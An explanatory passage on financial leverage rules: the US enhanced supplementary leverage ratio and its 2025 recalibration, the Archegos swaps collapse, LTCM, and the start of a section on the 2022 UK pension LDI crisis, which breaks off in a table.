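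Congress made a narrower change the same year. It let custody banks, which look after securities for investors, exclude central bank deposits linked to client accounts from their exposure. These deposits carry almost no risk of loss, and they can grow suddenly when clients sell securities for cash.

The next change came during the pandemic. In March 2020 investors sold huge amounts of Treasuries (US government bonds), and trading conditions quickly deteriorated in a market that is normally one of the world's most liquid. Primary dealers, which trade directly with the Federal Reserve and stand ready to buy from investors, were reluctant to hold more Treasuries. From 1 April the Federal Reserve let holding companies exclude Treasuries and reserves (deposits at the Federal Reserve) from their exposure. In May the agencies offered insured banks the same exclusion, but banks that used it needed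 approval for payouts such as dividends.

The exclusion was due to end on 31 March 2021. Bank trade associations asked for an extension, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown urged regulators to refuse. On 19 March the Federal Reserve announced that the exclusion would end on schedule. It also said it would soon ask for comments on permanent changes to the ratio, but it did not propose any until 2025.

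### A fixed number that tightened by itself

By then the ratio constrained banks more than it had in 2014, because they held more safe assets. Suppose a banking group has a total exposure of 900 and risk-weighted assets of 380, and must hold capital equal to 13% of its risk-weighted assets. The risk-weighted rule requires 49.4 of capital and the 5% leverage ratio requires 45, so the leverage ratio does not bind. Customers then deposit another 100, which the group places at the Federal Reserve. Reserves have a risk weight of zero, so the risk-weighted requirement stays at 49.4, but the leverage requirement rises to 50 and becomes the binding requirement, even though the group has taken on no more credit risk.

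US banks increased their Treasury holdings from about $700 billion before the pandemic (3% of their assets) to $1.8 trillion in March 2026 (about 5.5%), according to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026). Government borrowing also expands dealers' balance sheets directly. Each dollar of new Treasury notes and bonds added about 21 cents to those balance sheets on the day buyers paid, and clients' demand for financing accounted for two thirds of that increase, according to EconoTimes' *Treasury issuance expands dealer balance sheets, Fed research finds* (2026).

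When the agencies reviewed the standard in 2025, it was the binding requirement for almost all of the eight largest groups. Fender and Lewrick used a rule of thumb for the Basel ratio that a backstop should bind at most half of banks.

### The 2025 rule at one bank

In June 2025 the three agencies returned to the 2018 idea and proposed setting the buffer for both a group and its insured bank at half the group's systemic surcharge. They received about 40 comments and adopted the final rule in November, with little change except a 1% cap on the buffer for insured banks. The FDIC and OCC approved it unanimously and the Federal Reserve's board by five votes to two, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Regulators Finalize eSLR Recalibration for Big Banks, Effective 2026*. Banks could adopt it from 1 January 2026, three months before it became mandatory.

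The Federal Reserve calculates each group's surcharge in two ways. Method 1 follows the international standard. Method 2 gives weight to short-term borrowing from markets and usually produces a higher figure. A group's risk-weighted requirement uses the higher of the two, but the new leverage buffer uses only method 1.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has a method 1 surcharge of 2.5%, so the rule works out as follows:

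| | 2014 standard | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 3% + 2% = 5% | 3% + half of 2.5% = 4.25% |
| Insured bank | 6% | 3% + 1.25%, capped at 1% = 4% |
| Highest leverage multiple, group | 20 | 23.5 |
| Highest leverage multiple, insured bank | 16.7 | 25 |

Insured banks used to face a stricter limit than the holding companies that own them, and now face a looser one. An insured bank that fell below 6% used to lose its "well capitalized" status. Now, one that falls below the new level faces limits on payouts, as a holding company does.

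### How a cut can be both 1.4% and 28%

The agencies' press release, reprinted in Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*, put the reduction in required capital at less than 2% for the holding companies. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the rule, emphasised the reduction of $219 billion, or 28%, at the insured banks. His figure for the holding companies, $13 billion or 1.4%, is consistent with the press release.

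The difference arises because a bank must satisfy several capital requirements at once, and the highest one determines how much capital it needs. Suppose the invented group now has an exposure of 1,000 and the same surcharge as JPMorgan, and its insured bank has an exposure of 800, balance-sheet assets of 690 and risk-weighted assets of 340. The insured bank's risk-weighted requirement is only 8.5%, because the systemic surcharge and the buffer based on the Federal Reserve's stress tests apply only to the group.

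| Capital required by | Group, before | Group, after | Insured bank, before | Insured bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced leverage ratio | 50 | 42.5 | 48 | 32 |
| Older leverage ratio | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Risk-weighted requirement | 49.4 | 49.4 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Highest of the three | 50 | 49.4 | 48 | 34.5 |

The group's requirement falls by 0.6, or 1.2%, because its risk-weighted requirement was just below the old leverage requirement and is now the binding one. The insured bank has no other requirement just below its old leverage requirement, so its requirement falls by 13.5, or 28%.

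The insured bank can now pay up to 13.5 to its parent. As the agencies say, the parent can't pass most of this on to shareholders, because the group as a whole still needs 49.4. But the money no longer has to stay in the bank, where it protects depositors and the insurance fund. The SEC's 2004 rule similarly let investment banks move capital out of their broker-dealers. The agencies expect a holding company to support its bank if the bank gets into trouble. Barr replied that many holding companies have not done so, including Silicon Valley Bank's parent in 2023, and that the agencies had never written the regulations on such support that Congress required in 2010.

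The small reduction for groups also depends on the risk-weighted requirement staying where it is. Barr calculated that, without the risk-weighted requirement, the rule would have cut the holding companies' requirement by $209 billion. If regulators later lowered the invented group's risk-weighted requirement from 13% to 11%, the group would need 41.8 to meet it and 42.5 to meet the leverage ratio. Its total requirement would have fallen by 15%, from 50 to 42.5. Under the 2014 standard, the leverage ratio would have kept the total at 50 despite the same cut.

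But the 1.4% figure understates how much room the rule creates for safe assets. With 50 of capital, the invented group could have an exposure of 1,000 under the old ratio and 1,176 under the new one, so it could add 176 of Treasuries, which have a risk weight of zero, without raising capital.

### Should the limit bind?

The agencies mainly argued that a binding leverage ratio gives banks a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones. They wanted the ratio to be a backstop to the risk-weighted requirement, and estimated that it would no longer bind any of the eight groups under the new rule. They also noted that the formula matches the Basel standard.

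Some commenters rejected the proposal's premise and wanted the leverage ratio to have an equal or leading role, because risk weights miss some dangers. Treasuries have a risk weight of zero because the US government is unlikely to default, but their prices still fall when interest rates rise. Losses of this kind helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. One commenter pointed out that the agencies could remove the bad incentive by raising risk-weighted requirements instead of relaxing the leverage ratio. In the invented group, raising the risk-weighted requirement from 13% to 13.5% would have been enough to make it binding, at 51.3.

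Barr's objection was narrower. He could have supported "a much more modest adjustment" if the agencies had also carried out the international reforms to risk weights. He argued that a lower leverage ratio gives banks more reason to push their average risk weights down, as the largest ones had recently been doing. A leverage ratio is supposed to limit this behaviour, and the Bank of England has seen something similar at British banks.

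He also objected to method 1, which he thought the agencies used only because it allowed a larger reduction. The agencies had acknowledged that method 1 produces a lower requirement, which they considered appropriate for a backstop. Most of the new range of 3.5% to 4.25% is below the 4% to 5% that earlier research by Fender and Lewrick found consistent with risk-weighted requirements.

### Does relief improve Treasury trading?

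Dealers can steady the Treasury market by buying when other investors want to sell, as long as they have room on their balance sheets. Zhiguo He, Stefan Nagel and Zhaogang Song argued in 2022 that limits on dealers' balance sheets explain why Treasury yields rose relative to the rates on comparable interest-rate swaps in March 2020, unlike in the crisis of 2007–2009, when they fell. In their model, dealers short of balance-sheet space demand a higher return for holding Treasuries. This supports the idea that balance-sheet space matters, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage came from the leverage ratio. Barr pointed out that dealers also limit their positions with their own value-at-risk models, which tighten when prices become volatile.

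The 2020 exclusion is a poor test. The St. Louis Fed found that the largest banks' Treasury holdings surged when it began and later fell partway back. But deposits were also surging because of government support payments, and demand for loans was weak, so banks had cash to invest anyway. The Federal Reserve had also been buying Treasuries for more than two weeks when the exclusion began, at up to $75 billion a day, and those purchases probably did far more to calm the market. No disruption like that of March 2020 followed when the exclusion ended in 2021, but markets were calm at the time.

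The evidence from 2026 is somewhat better. Primary dealers' net holdings reached 1.8% of federal debt in March and April, the highest share since 2008, according to BNP Paribas' *United States* (2026). Markets were uneasy because of the conflict with Iran, and the large banks absorbed some Treasuries that had no other buyers. Treasuries in the eight groups' trading portfolios grew from 3.54% of leverage exposure in 2025 to 4.13% in the first quarter of 2026. BNP Paribas credits the lower ratio with having "helped preserve" liquidity, but it is itself a Treasury dealer. In those months, the Federal Reserve also supported the market by buying a large part of new short-term Treasury issues, and the Treasury did so by buying back older bonds.

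The same data offer less support for the cut at insured banks. The large banks keep most of their investment Treasuries in these subsidiaries, and those holdings made up 6.52% of exposure, compared with 6.55% the year before. They may not have grown partly because leverage requirements still bind, or nearly bind, seven of the nine largest insured banks. At six of the nine, the older leverage ratio is stricter than the new one, as in the example above, so part of the cut did not reduce the capital they must hold.

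Later figures are more favourable. Treasury holdings at the largest banks had reached a record by September (Buttle, 2026, *Citi, Goldman and Wells Fargo drive $74bn AFS securities surge*). In October Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were using their new capacity to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). But these holdings had already been growing for several years before the rule, so the record does not show how much the rule added.

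Banks can also use the room for other things. Trading assets at the eight groups rose from $2.5 trillion at the end of 2024 to nearly $3.7 trillion in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Largest US banks' trading assets near $3.7 trillion, St. Louis Fed says* (2026). The total includes shares, loans and derivatives as well as Treasuries. Part of the rise came before the rule took effect, and the St. Louis Fed did not estimate in its analysis how much of it the rule caused.

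The most important question is whether banks will still be able to buy in a severe crisis. Barr warned that if they use up the extra room in normal times, they will have none left when investors next rush to sell. Like the funds in the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, banks can buy in a crisis only if they enter it below their limit. A buffer that fell automatically in times of stress would have addressed this more directly. The agencies considered one but decided against it, arguing that the new rule already left enough room and that buffers are there for banks to use.

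### Other cuts since 2025

The agencies have also loosened the leverage rule for small banks. Since 2020, a qualifying bank with less than $10 billion of assets has been able to ignore risk weights if it meets a higher leverage requirement, the community bank leverage ratio. In November 2025 the agencies proposed lowering this ratio from 9% to the legal minimum of 8%, which would raise maximum leverage from about 11 to 12.5 times capital. The overhaul makes the option available to 348 more banks and excludes only 60 community banks, according to *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026). Even at 8%, a bank that chooses this option needs twice the leverage ratio of JPMorgan's insured bank, though it has no risk-weighted requirement.

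In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changes to the risk-weighted requirements of large banks. Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing Financial Regulation*, said the proposals would replace two sets of risk-weighted calculations with one, reduce overlaps with the stress tests and recalibrate the systemic surcharge. The surcharge formula would also be indexed to economic growth. Its coefficients are now fixed, so economic growth and inflation can raise a group's surcharge even if the group has become no more important. The SEC's $5 billion threshold of 2004, by contrast, became weaker as firms grew.

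Bowman said the Federal Reserve had judged each requirement on its merits instead of aiming for a particular level of total capital. This approach can miss how the requirements interact. The agencies described the leverage cut as small because risk-weighted requirements would keep total capital up, but within four months the Federal Reserve proposed lowering those requirements too. BNP Paribas expects that the proposals could make the leverage ratio bind at group level again. That would bring back the incentive problem the 2025 rule was meant to solve and create a reason to cut the ratio further.

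Large banks pressed the Federal Reserve for further changes in June, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). Critics think the whole programme dismantles the protections adopted after 2008. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Best Protection Against Financial Crises Is Being Destroyed*, worries that banks with less capital will lend to riskier borrowers. The Federal Reserve's board was due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

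### Recalibration or industry pressure

Large banks wanted the leverage ratio cut, and nearly all the trade associations and large banks that commented on the 2025 proposal supported it. FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* quotes Greg Baer, who heads the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, as saying the proposal would leave banks "exceedingly well capitalized". The timing also followed elections. The first proposal came during Trump's first term, the temporary relief ended two months after Joe Biden took office, and the successful proposal came in Trump's second term, within weeks of Bowman succeeding Barr as head of supervision. GlobeSt's *Big Banks Secure Capital Relief on Treasury Holdings* (2025) links the rule to the administration's wish to ease post-crisis limits and have banks buy more government bonds.

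But none of this shows that the change was wrong. Banks would have asked for a lower ratio whether or not the old one was too high. Safe assets had grown, the Federal Reserve had promised in 2021 to review the ratio, and even Barr accepted that some adjustment could be reasonable. The agencies also turned down requests to help banks further by capping the buffer for holding companies, giving custody banks a separate calibration or excluding Treasuries that broker-dealers hold for trading.

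If the problem was that safe assets had increased banks' exposure, the US agencies could have excluded some of those assets from the exposure measure and raised the required percentage to compensate. The Bank of England did this when it excluded central bank reserves from the UK measure. Exclusions invite requests for more exceptions, and they favour some assets over others, which the US agencies said they did not want to do. The agencies instead lowered the requirement, which gives banks room for more of any asset, including assets that had nothing to do with the problem.

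The reduction for insured banks fits the stated purpose least well. Barr observed that Treasury trading happens mainly in broker-dealers, while most of the reduction in capital is at the insured banks. Supporters replied that insured banks also hold Treasuries and lend against them. Their argument justifies some reduction, but it doesn't explain the 1% cap, which the agencies added after the comment period. Supporters had asked for a cap so that future increases in the surcharge would not tighten the rule, and some had suggested 2%. The law firm Chapman put the buffers under the original proposal at 0.5% to 1.25%, so a 2% cap would have affected no bank at the time. The 1% cap immediately lowered the requirement for the banks with the largest surcharges.

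The evidence supports an adjustment for the groups more strongly than it supports the size of the cut at their banks. It cannot show whether the agencies went further because of lobbying or because their new leaders sincerely believed that banks held too much capital, though the effect on the limit is the same either way. A better test will come if Treasuries and reserves shrink as a share of banks' assets. Average risk weights would then rise, and the reasoning behind the cut would justify a higher leverage requirement. The 2025 rule ties the buffer to each group's systemic importance, so it would not raise the requirement in response.

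## Archegos and leverage hidden in swaps

A leverage ratio limits a bank's own borrowing and leaves its clients' borrowing to other rules. Few of those rules applied to Archegos Capital Management, a New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. In the year to March 2021, it built more than $160 billion of positions, mostly through contracts that counted neither as loans nor as ownership of shares. It then collapsed within a week. Its banks lost about $10 billion, with just over half of the losses at Credit Suisse, according to Hetzner (2021).

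Most of the public evidence comes from two documents. A committee of Credit Suisse's directors published the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) after a law firm conducted more than 80 interviews with current and former employees. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) sets out its allegations against Hwang and three colleagues. A criminal jury later convicted Hwang and one of the colleagues on similar charges.

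### How a total return swap works

In a total return swap on a share, a bank pays a client the gains on the share, and the client pays the bank the losses plus a fee that resembles interest. Credit Suisse gives the example of a client with $5,000 who wants the gains and losses on $25,000 of a company's shares. With an ordinary margin loan, the client would borrow $20,000, buy the shares and pledge them to the bank. A swap works differently:

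1. The client deposits $5,000 with the bank as initial margin.
2. The bank promises to pay the client any rise in the shares' value above $25,000. The client promises to pay any fall below it, as well as the fee.
3. The bank buys $25,000 of the shares for itself. Its gains on them cover what it owes the client if the price rises, so it earns the fee whichever way the price moves.
4. Each day, the side that has gained can demand the change in value in cash, called variation margin.

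Under either arrangement, the client makes $3,000 minus interest if the shares rise to $28,000 and loses $3,000 plus interest if they fall to $22,000. But the swap client owns no shares and has no loan, so the Federal Reserve's 50% requirement on loans to buy shares does not apply.

The bank is at risk only if the client stops paying. It then holds shares it has no reason to own and has to sell them for whatever buyers will pay. The initial margin is meant to cover any fall in price between the client's default and the sale, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the size of that margin. The table shows what a client can do with $15 million at different margins.

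| Initial margin | Position | Leverage multiple | Fall that wipes out the client | Loss after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 million | 2 | 50% | $3 million |
| 20% | $75 million | 5 | 20% | $7.5 million |
| 15% | $100 million | 6.7 | 15% | $10 million |
| 7.5% | $200 million | 13.3 | 7.5% | $20 million |

Credit Suisse required an average margin of 20% on Archegos's swaps until 2019 and 7.5% on new ones after that. The shares Archegos bought with ordinary loans from Credit Suisse were subject to a 15% minimum, which FINRA sets for large investors whose brokers calculate margin on the whole portfolio. For a client like this, the Federal Reserve's 50% requirement was no longer the effective limit even on open borrowing.

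### Gains that paid for more shares

Swaps with low margins make the pyramiding that Congress feared in 1934 much easier. If the price rises by 10%, the investor in the top row of the table gains $3 million and can buy another $3 million of shares. The client in the bottom row gains $20 million in cash, which is enough initial margin for $267 million of new swaps, more than doubling its position. The bank then buys shares to hedge the new swaps, which can push the price up again.

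Credit Suisse also kept the initial margin on each swap fixed in dollars for the life of the contract, typically two years. If the $25,000 of shares in its example rise to $30,000, the $5,000 of margin falls from 20% of the position to 16.7%, and the client can withdraw the $5,000 gain. By September 2020, the average margin on Archegos's swaps at the bank was 5.9%.

In July 2020 Archegos had exposure to 49 million shares of the media company ViacomCBS, worth $1.2 billion. By 22 March 2021 it had exposure to 286 million shares, more than half the company, worth $28.6 billion. Its exposure had grown almost sixfold in shares, and the share price had risen about fourfold. When an Archegos analyst asked in June 2020 whether a rise in ViacomCBS's share price was a sign of strength, Hwang replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying." The SEC alleges that Archegos bought heavily in the last half hour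 of trading because its margin depended on closing prices.

ViacomCBS traded at about $40 in early January 2021, $100 on 22 March and $41.71 a month later. Studies of the American margin requirement found little sign of pyramiding in the market as a whole, but a single investor, Archegos, dominated a handful of shares, and their rise and fall looks much like what the theory of pyramiding predicts. Other events also moved ViacomCBS's price. A former Archegos trader conceded at Hwang's trial that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had once lifted the shares, according to Law360's *USA v. Hwang*.

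### Four days in March 2021

The next table tracks Archegos's equity and gross exposure in billions of dollars. Gross exposure is the sum of its bets on rising and falling prices. The last row uses the figures Archegos gave its banks.

| Date | Equity | Gross exposure | Leverage multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 January 2021 | 7.7 | 54 | 7.0 |
| 22 March 2021 | 36 | 160 | 4.4 |
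| 25 March 2021 | 9 to 10 | 120 | 12 to 13 |

Archegos was less leveraged at its peak than a year earlier because its paper gains had grown faster than its positions. Anyone watching only its leverage ratio would have thought it was becoming safer.

The danger came from combining leverage with concentration. Archegos's ten largest holdings were worth about $97 billion, or 2.7 times its equity. A 37% fall in those holdings would have wiped out that equity, and nobody could sell such large holdings quickly without pushing their prices down. Archegos itself estimated in early March that selling its largest positions would take months.

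After the market closed on Monday 22 March, ViacomCBS announced a $3 billion share sale. Its share price fell by about 10% on Tuesday. Archegos added $2.6 billion of positions, mostly in its largest holdings, to try to support their prices. Its equity still dropped from $36.2 billion to $32.7 billion, and its banks demanded $2.5 billion.

On Wednesday ViacomCBS priced the new shares at only $85. New US rules on foreign companies also hurt Archegos's Chinese holdings, and one of them, Tencent Music, fell by 20%. By then Archegos had almost no cash. Its chief risk officer, Scott Becker, persuaded one bank to return $248 million of spare margin by claiming that the firm still had $9 billion on hand. By evening Archegos's equity was $16.9 billion, 48% less than the day before, and it could not meet the $10.7 billion of margin calls it expected the next day.

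Archegos's equity fell to $9.2 billion on Thursday. That evening it asked its banks not to declare a default while it sold its positions gradually. A slow sale would probably have raised more money for the banks as a group, but each bank could do better by selling before the others. The banks declined, according to Credit Suisse, which declared a default on Friday morning and began to sell. The SEC describes talks that continued into the weekend and ended without an agreement.

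Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Nomura reported losing about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $911 million and UBS about $860 million, while Goldman Sachs called its losses immaterial. Some investors sued Goldman and Morgan Stanley, alleging that the banks had used inside knowledge to sell early and avoid billions of dollars in losses, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The claims failed because Archegos and its banks did not owe the duties that insider trading law depends on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025). The ruling therefore does not settle what the banks knew when they sold.

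According to the US indictment of Hwang, more than $100 billion in market value was lost within days (Fortune, 2024). Part of that value existed only because Archegos's buying had raised the share prices. But people who had bought shares at those prices lost real money, even though they had no part in the contracts between Archegos and its banks.

### Why no limit stopped it

Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. US law exempts family offices from registering as investment advisers and from filing the confidential reports on borrowing that hedge funds file. Hwang had run a hedge fund until 2012, when he pleaded guilty on its behalf in an insider trading case, returned his investors' money and turned the firm into Archegos. The exemption is reasonable if only the family can lose money, but Archegos's lenders and other shareholders lost billions.

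Investors who own more than 5% of a listed US company must disclose their stake, but Archegos's swaps did not count towards the 5%. When Archegos approached that level in a company, it generally stopped buying the shares and used swaps instead. Becker sent round a daily report to make sure that Archegos never exceeded 5%. The public could see the shares that the banks had bought to hedge the swaps, but not which client the swaps were with.

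Each bank saw only its own contracts and relied on Archegos for information about the rest. Becker told one bank after another that the largest position was about 35% of Archegos's capital. In November 2020 he and the head trader, William Tomita, told another bank it was 30%, when it was 98%.

In February 2021, a bank employee noticed that the main disclosed holders of GSX, a Chinese education company, were banks, and suspected that Archegos might be behind nearly 20% of the shares. Tomita attributed the banks' holdings to other investors' swaps. Archegos actually had exposure to about 59% of the company, and the bank then let it add more.

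Credit Suisse had enough information to act despite Archegos's lies. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, saying a rival bank offered them. Credit Suisse cut its standard rate to 7.5% but kept the right to demand more if a position became too large relative to daily trading volume. Archegos's positions regularly became that large, but the bank never demanded the extra margin, apparently because it feared losing the client.

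Credit Suisse's internal limits also failed. In July 2020 the bank estimated that it could lose $828 million on Archegos in a severe market fall, well above its limit of $250 million. It then tested Archegos against a milder scenario called "Bad Week" instead. Archegos breached the limit under that scenario too, and early in 2021 the bank doubled the limit.

Credit Suisse had recently made a similar mistake. In March 2020 it lost $214 million on Malachite, another fund with fixed margins, from which it had earned $6.9 million in total. It responded by creating a committee to watch for risky clients. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for reducing the risk, and it did not discuss the client again until March 2021.

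By February 2021 the bank's software engineers had calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the margin rules for its ordinary share loans, which adjusted the margin as prices and risks changed. A manager had a colleague draft gentler terms that required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored them. On 8 March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of earlier gains that Archegos had left on deposit.

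If Credit Suisse had collected the $3 billion in February, its loss might have been closer to $2.5 billion. This assumes that Archegos could have paid without selling, which is doubtful if its other banks had also collected more margin. A Credit Suisse analyst worried at the time that higher margins across several banks could force a liquidation. By then there may have been no safe way to raise margins, whereas keeping the margin at 20% in 2019 would have slowed the position's growth without forcing any sale.

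The Basel leverage ratio counted the shares that Credit Suisse held as hedges. But the ratio's 3% minimum, applied to the bank's roughly $20 billion exposure to Archegos, comes to $0.6 billion, about a ninth of the eventual loss. The ratio applies one percentage to all of a bank's exposure, so it isn't designed to detect a client who has put everything into ten stocks.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

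Banks had made similar mistakes with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly failed in September 1998. It had begun that year with about $4.8 billion of equity and about $125 billion of assets, a leverage multiple of more than 25. Its derivatives had a notional value (the value of the assets they referred to) of about $1.4 trillion. Many of its banks took no initial margin on its swaps, and none knew how large its positions were elsewhere. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the lenders together, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion, which allowed them to wind the fund down slowly. Archegos's banks did not manage to cooperate in this way in 2021.

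The President's Working Group on Financial Markets consisted of the heads of the same four agencies that had debated futures margins after 1987. In April 1999, it recommended that large hedge funds report publicly on their risks every quarter and that banks examine their clients' total leverage more carefully. It did not recommend a direct limit on hedge funds' leverage. Congress considered bills on public disclosure but passed none. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to confidential reports by hedge funds, but it exempted family offices, so these reports would not have covered Archegos.

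### What should count as leverage

A leverage limit has to define what it counts, and borrowers can often get the same gains and losses from something outside the definition. Investors had long got around the Federal Reserve's rule this way, and Archegos did so with swaps. This can happen without anyone breaking the rule. Banks would have offered swaps to honest clients too, partly because some clients expected tax advantages.

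The obvious remedy is to count every contract by the gains and losses it produces, so that a swap on $25,000 of shares counts the same as owning them. But it is hard to decide how to count positions that offset each other. The $1.4 trillion figure for LTCM's derivatives greatly overstated its risk because many of them cancelled each other out, while the $125 billion figure for its assets left most of the derivatives out. UK pension funds use derivatives to offset changes in the value of what they owe pensioners, and a measure that ignored this would count those derivatives as adding risk when they reduce it.

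Subtracting offsetting positions creates the opposite problem. Suppose a fund with equity of 36 has bet 100 on five shares rising and 60 on the whole market falling. Its gross exposure is 160, or 4.4 times its equity, but its net exposure is only 40, or 1.1 times its equity. If the whole market falls by 36%, the fund loses 36 on the shares and gains 21.6 on the hedge, so it survives. If only its five shares fall by 36%, it loses all its equity.

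Archegos had tens of billions of dollars of such hedges, according to the CFTC. Credit Suisse had asked for more of them instead of demanding more margin. They did little to protect the bank, and its report found that they gave Archegos grounds to increase its overall position. A rule that treats the hedges as fully effective would encourage other clients to do the same, but one that ignores them would discourage real hedging. Regulators can reduce both problems by giving hedges partial credit and charging more for concentrated positions, though this makes the rule more complicated and gives clients more to exploit.

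The rule also has to add up a client's positions at all its banks. Even a strict limit at each bank would not have limited Archegos's total, because Archegos could have opened an account at another bank. Most current rules limit or monitor the lender. To limit the borrower, someone would have to see all of its contracts and have the power to stop it from signing more.

### The response

Dealers have had to report swaps on US shares to central databases since 8 November 2021, according to CSFME, a research organisation for securities lending. The requirement came from the Dodd-Frank Act, so it would have taken effect even without Archegos. Regulators can use the data to add up a client's positions across dealers. The public can see individual trades but not the clients' names.

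Reporting helps only if somebody acts on it. Banks in Europe had to report their swaps to regulators before the collapse. The European Securities and Markets Authority used that data in a 2022 study to trace how Archegos's positions had grown, but this was more than a year too late to make a difference. American rules also required swap dealers to send regulators quarterly reports on their risks, as the trade magazine Risk.net pointed out in *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*. It is not known who at Credit Suisse was responsible for these reports.

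In December 2021 the SEC proposed a rule requiring anyone with a large enough swap position to publish it by the next business day. For swaps on shares, the requirement could apply from $300 million or from 5% of a company. Archegos's ViacomCBS position would have crossed the $300 million threshold well before it reached $1.2 billion in July 2020. Investors objected that rivals would copy their trades or trade against them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, and did not replace it.

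Supervisors mostly responded with guidance. In December 2021 the Federal Reserve advised banks to find out a fund's total size, leverage and largest positions, and to avoid margin terms that do not adjust to risk. The Basel Committee published broader guidelines in December 2024. Both documents are close to the advice banks received in 1999, and neither sets a minimum margin, so a bank can still lose a client to a less careful rival. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, $268.5 million over Archegos, and the British regulator added a fine of £87 million.

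In July 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Hwang and his finance chief, Patrick Halligan, of manipulating the market and lying to banks. Hwang's lawyer had argued that his trading was disastrous but legal. A judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison and Halligan to eight. Becker, who had cooperated with prosecutors, avoided prison. In December 2025 Hwang asked the court to cancel its order that he repay his victims, according to Law360. In January 2026 Burton, Natarajan and Eom reported in *Archegos founder Bill Hwang seeks pardon for fraud that cost banks US$10b* that he was free on bail while appealing his conviction and had applied for a presidential pardon.

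The prison sentences may deter people from lying to their banks, but they do not limit leverage for a family office that tells the truth, or for one whose banks never ask. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025) reports that appeal judges in the investors' lawsuit against Goldman and Morgan Stanley were uncomfortable with Archegos's hidden build-up but noted that the SEC allows such swaps.

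### What remains unseen in 2026

Regulators can now see far more than they could in early 2021, at least for swaps reported in the United States. But a bank still has to take a client's word for what positions the client has at other banks, and a shareholder in a company like ViacomCBS still has no way to learn that one investor has exposure to half of it. Family offices remain exempt from the reports that hedge funds file. If a regulator noticed a dangerous position in the data, it would have no US leverage cap to enforce against the family office itself and would have to work through the office's banks.

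Investors have continued to make large, concentrated bets with borrowed money. In July 2026 Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had managed well over $20 billion and invested heavily in AI companies, faced margin calls after their shares fell. It sold most of its stock portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). Hedgeweek reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter (*Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, 2026).

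In this sale, unlike the one in 2021, a single buyer took all of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money, and shares in the companies the fund held rose when the news came out. The fund had borrowed from banks, so the case doesn't show whether swaps are hiding other positions of this size. The outcome depended on a willing buyer with enough money, which no margin or disclosure rule can guarantee.

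## The 2022 UK pension fund crisis and resilience requirements outside banks

Archegos borrowed to bet on a few shares and hid the size of its bets, whereas UK pension schemes borrowed openly to reduce a risk and mostly bought government bonds. Even so, forced sales by their funds in September 2022 brought the British bond market close to breakdown, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds. The rule that followed requires the funds to be able to withstand a specified rise in interest rates, but does not cap their leverage. Hedge funds also borrow heavily against government bonds, and regulators have not yet decided what to require of them.

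### How a hedge created leverage

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement. The present value of these promises, the scheme's liabilities, rises when long-term interest rates fall. Long-dated gilts (UK government bonds) behave the same way, rising in price when their yield (the annual return a buyer earns at today's price) falls. A scheme with enough gilts is therefore protected against changes in interest rates.

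Many schemes could not afford enough gilts. More than 40% were in deficit in August 2021, according to a letter to Parliament from Bank of England deputy governor Cunliffe (2022). To close the gap, they also wanted shares and other assets with higher expected returns. Liability-driven investment (LDI) let them hold both. A scheme put part of its money into an LDI fund, which borrowed to buy more gilts than that money could cover. The fund usually borrowed through repo, selling gilts to a bank and agreeing to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. This amounts to a loan secured on the gilts.

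A hypothetical pension scheme has liabilities of 100 and assets of 90. It keeps 70 in shares and similar assets and puts 20 into an LDI fund, which borrows 40 and holds gilts worth 60. The fund has a leverage multiple of 3, but the loan makes the scheme safer because gilts worth 60 now rise and fall with 60 of the scheme's liabilities.

If yields rise by one percentage point (100 basis points), the price of a 20-year gilt falls by roughly 20%. The scheme's liabilities drop to 80 and the fund's gilts to 48. If the other assets hold their value, the scheme's deficit shrinks from 10 to 2. But the LDI fund's equity falls from 20 to 8.

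### One fund through a rise in yields

The bank in this example lent 40 against 40 of gilts, which left the fund with 20 of unpledged gilts. After the price fall, the pledged gilts are worth only 32, so the bank calls for another 8 of collateral. The fund's unpledged gilts are now worth 16, and it hands over half of them. Its leverage multiple is now 6. To get back to 3, it needs 8 in cash from the scheme, or it must sell 24 of gilts, half of its holdings.

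If the scheme's trustees can't send the money in time, the fund sells gilts. Other funds are selling too, so yields rise by another 50 basis points and gilt prices fall a further 10%.

| | Gilts | Debt | Equity | Leverage multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
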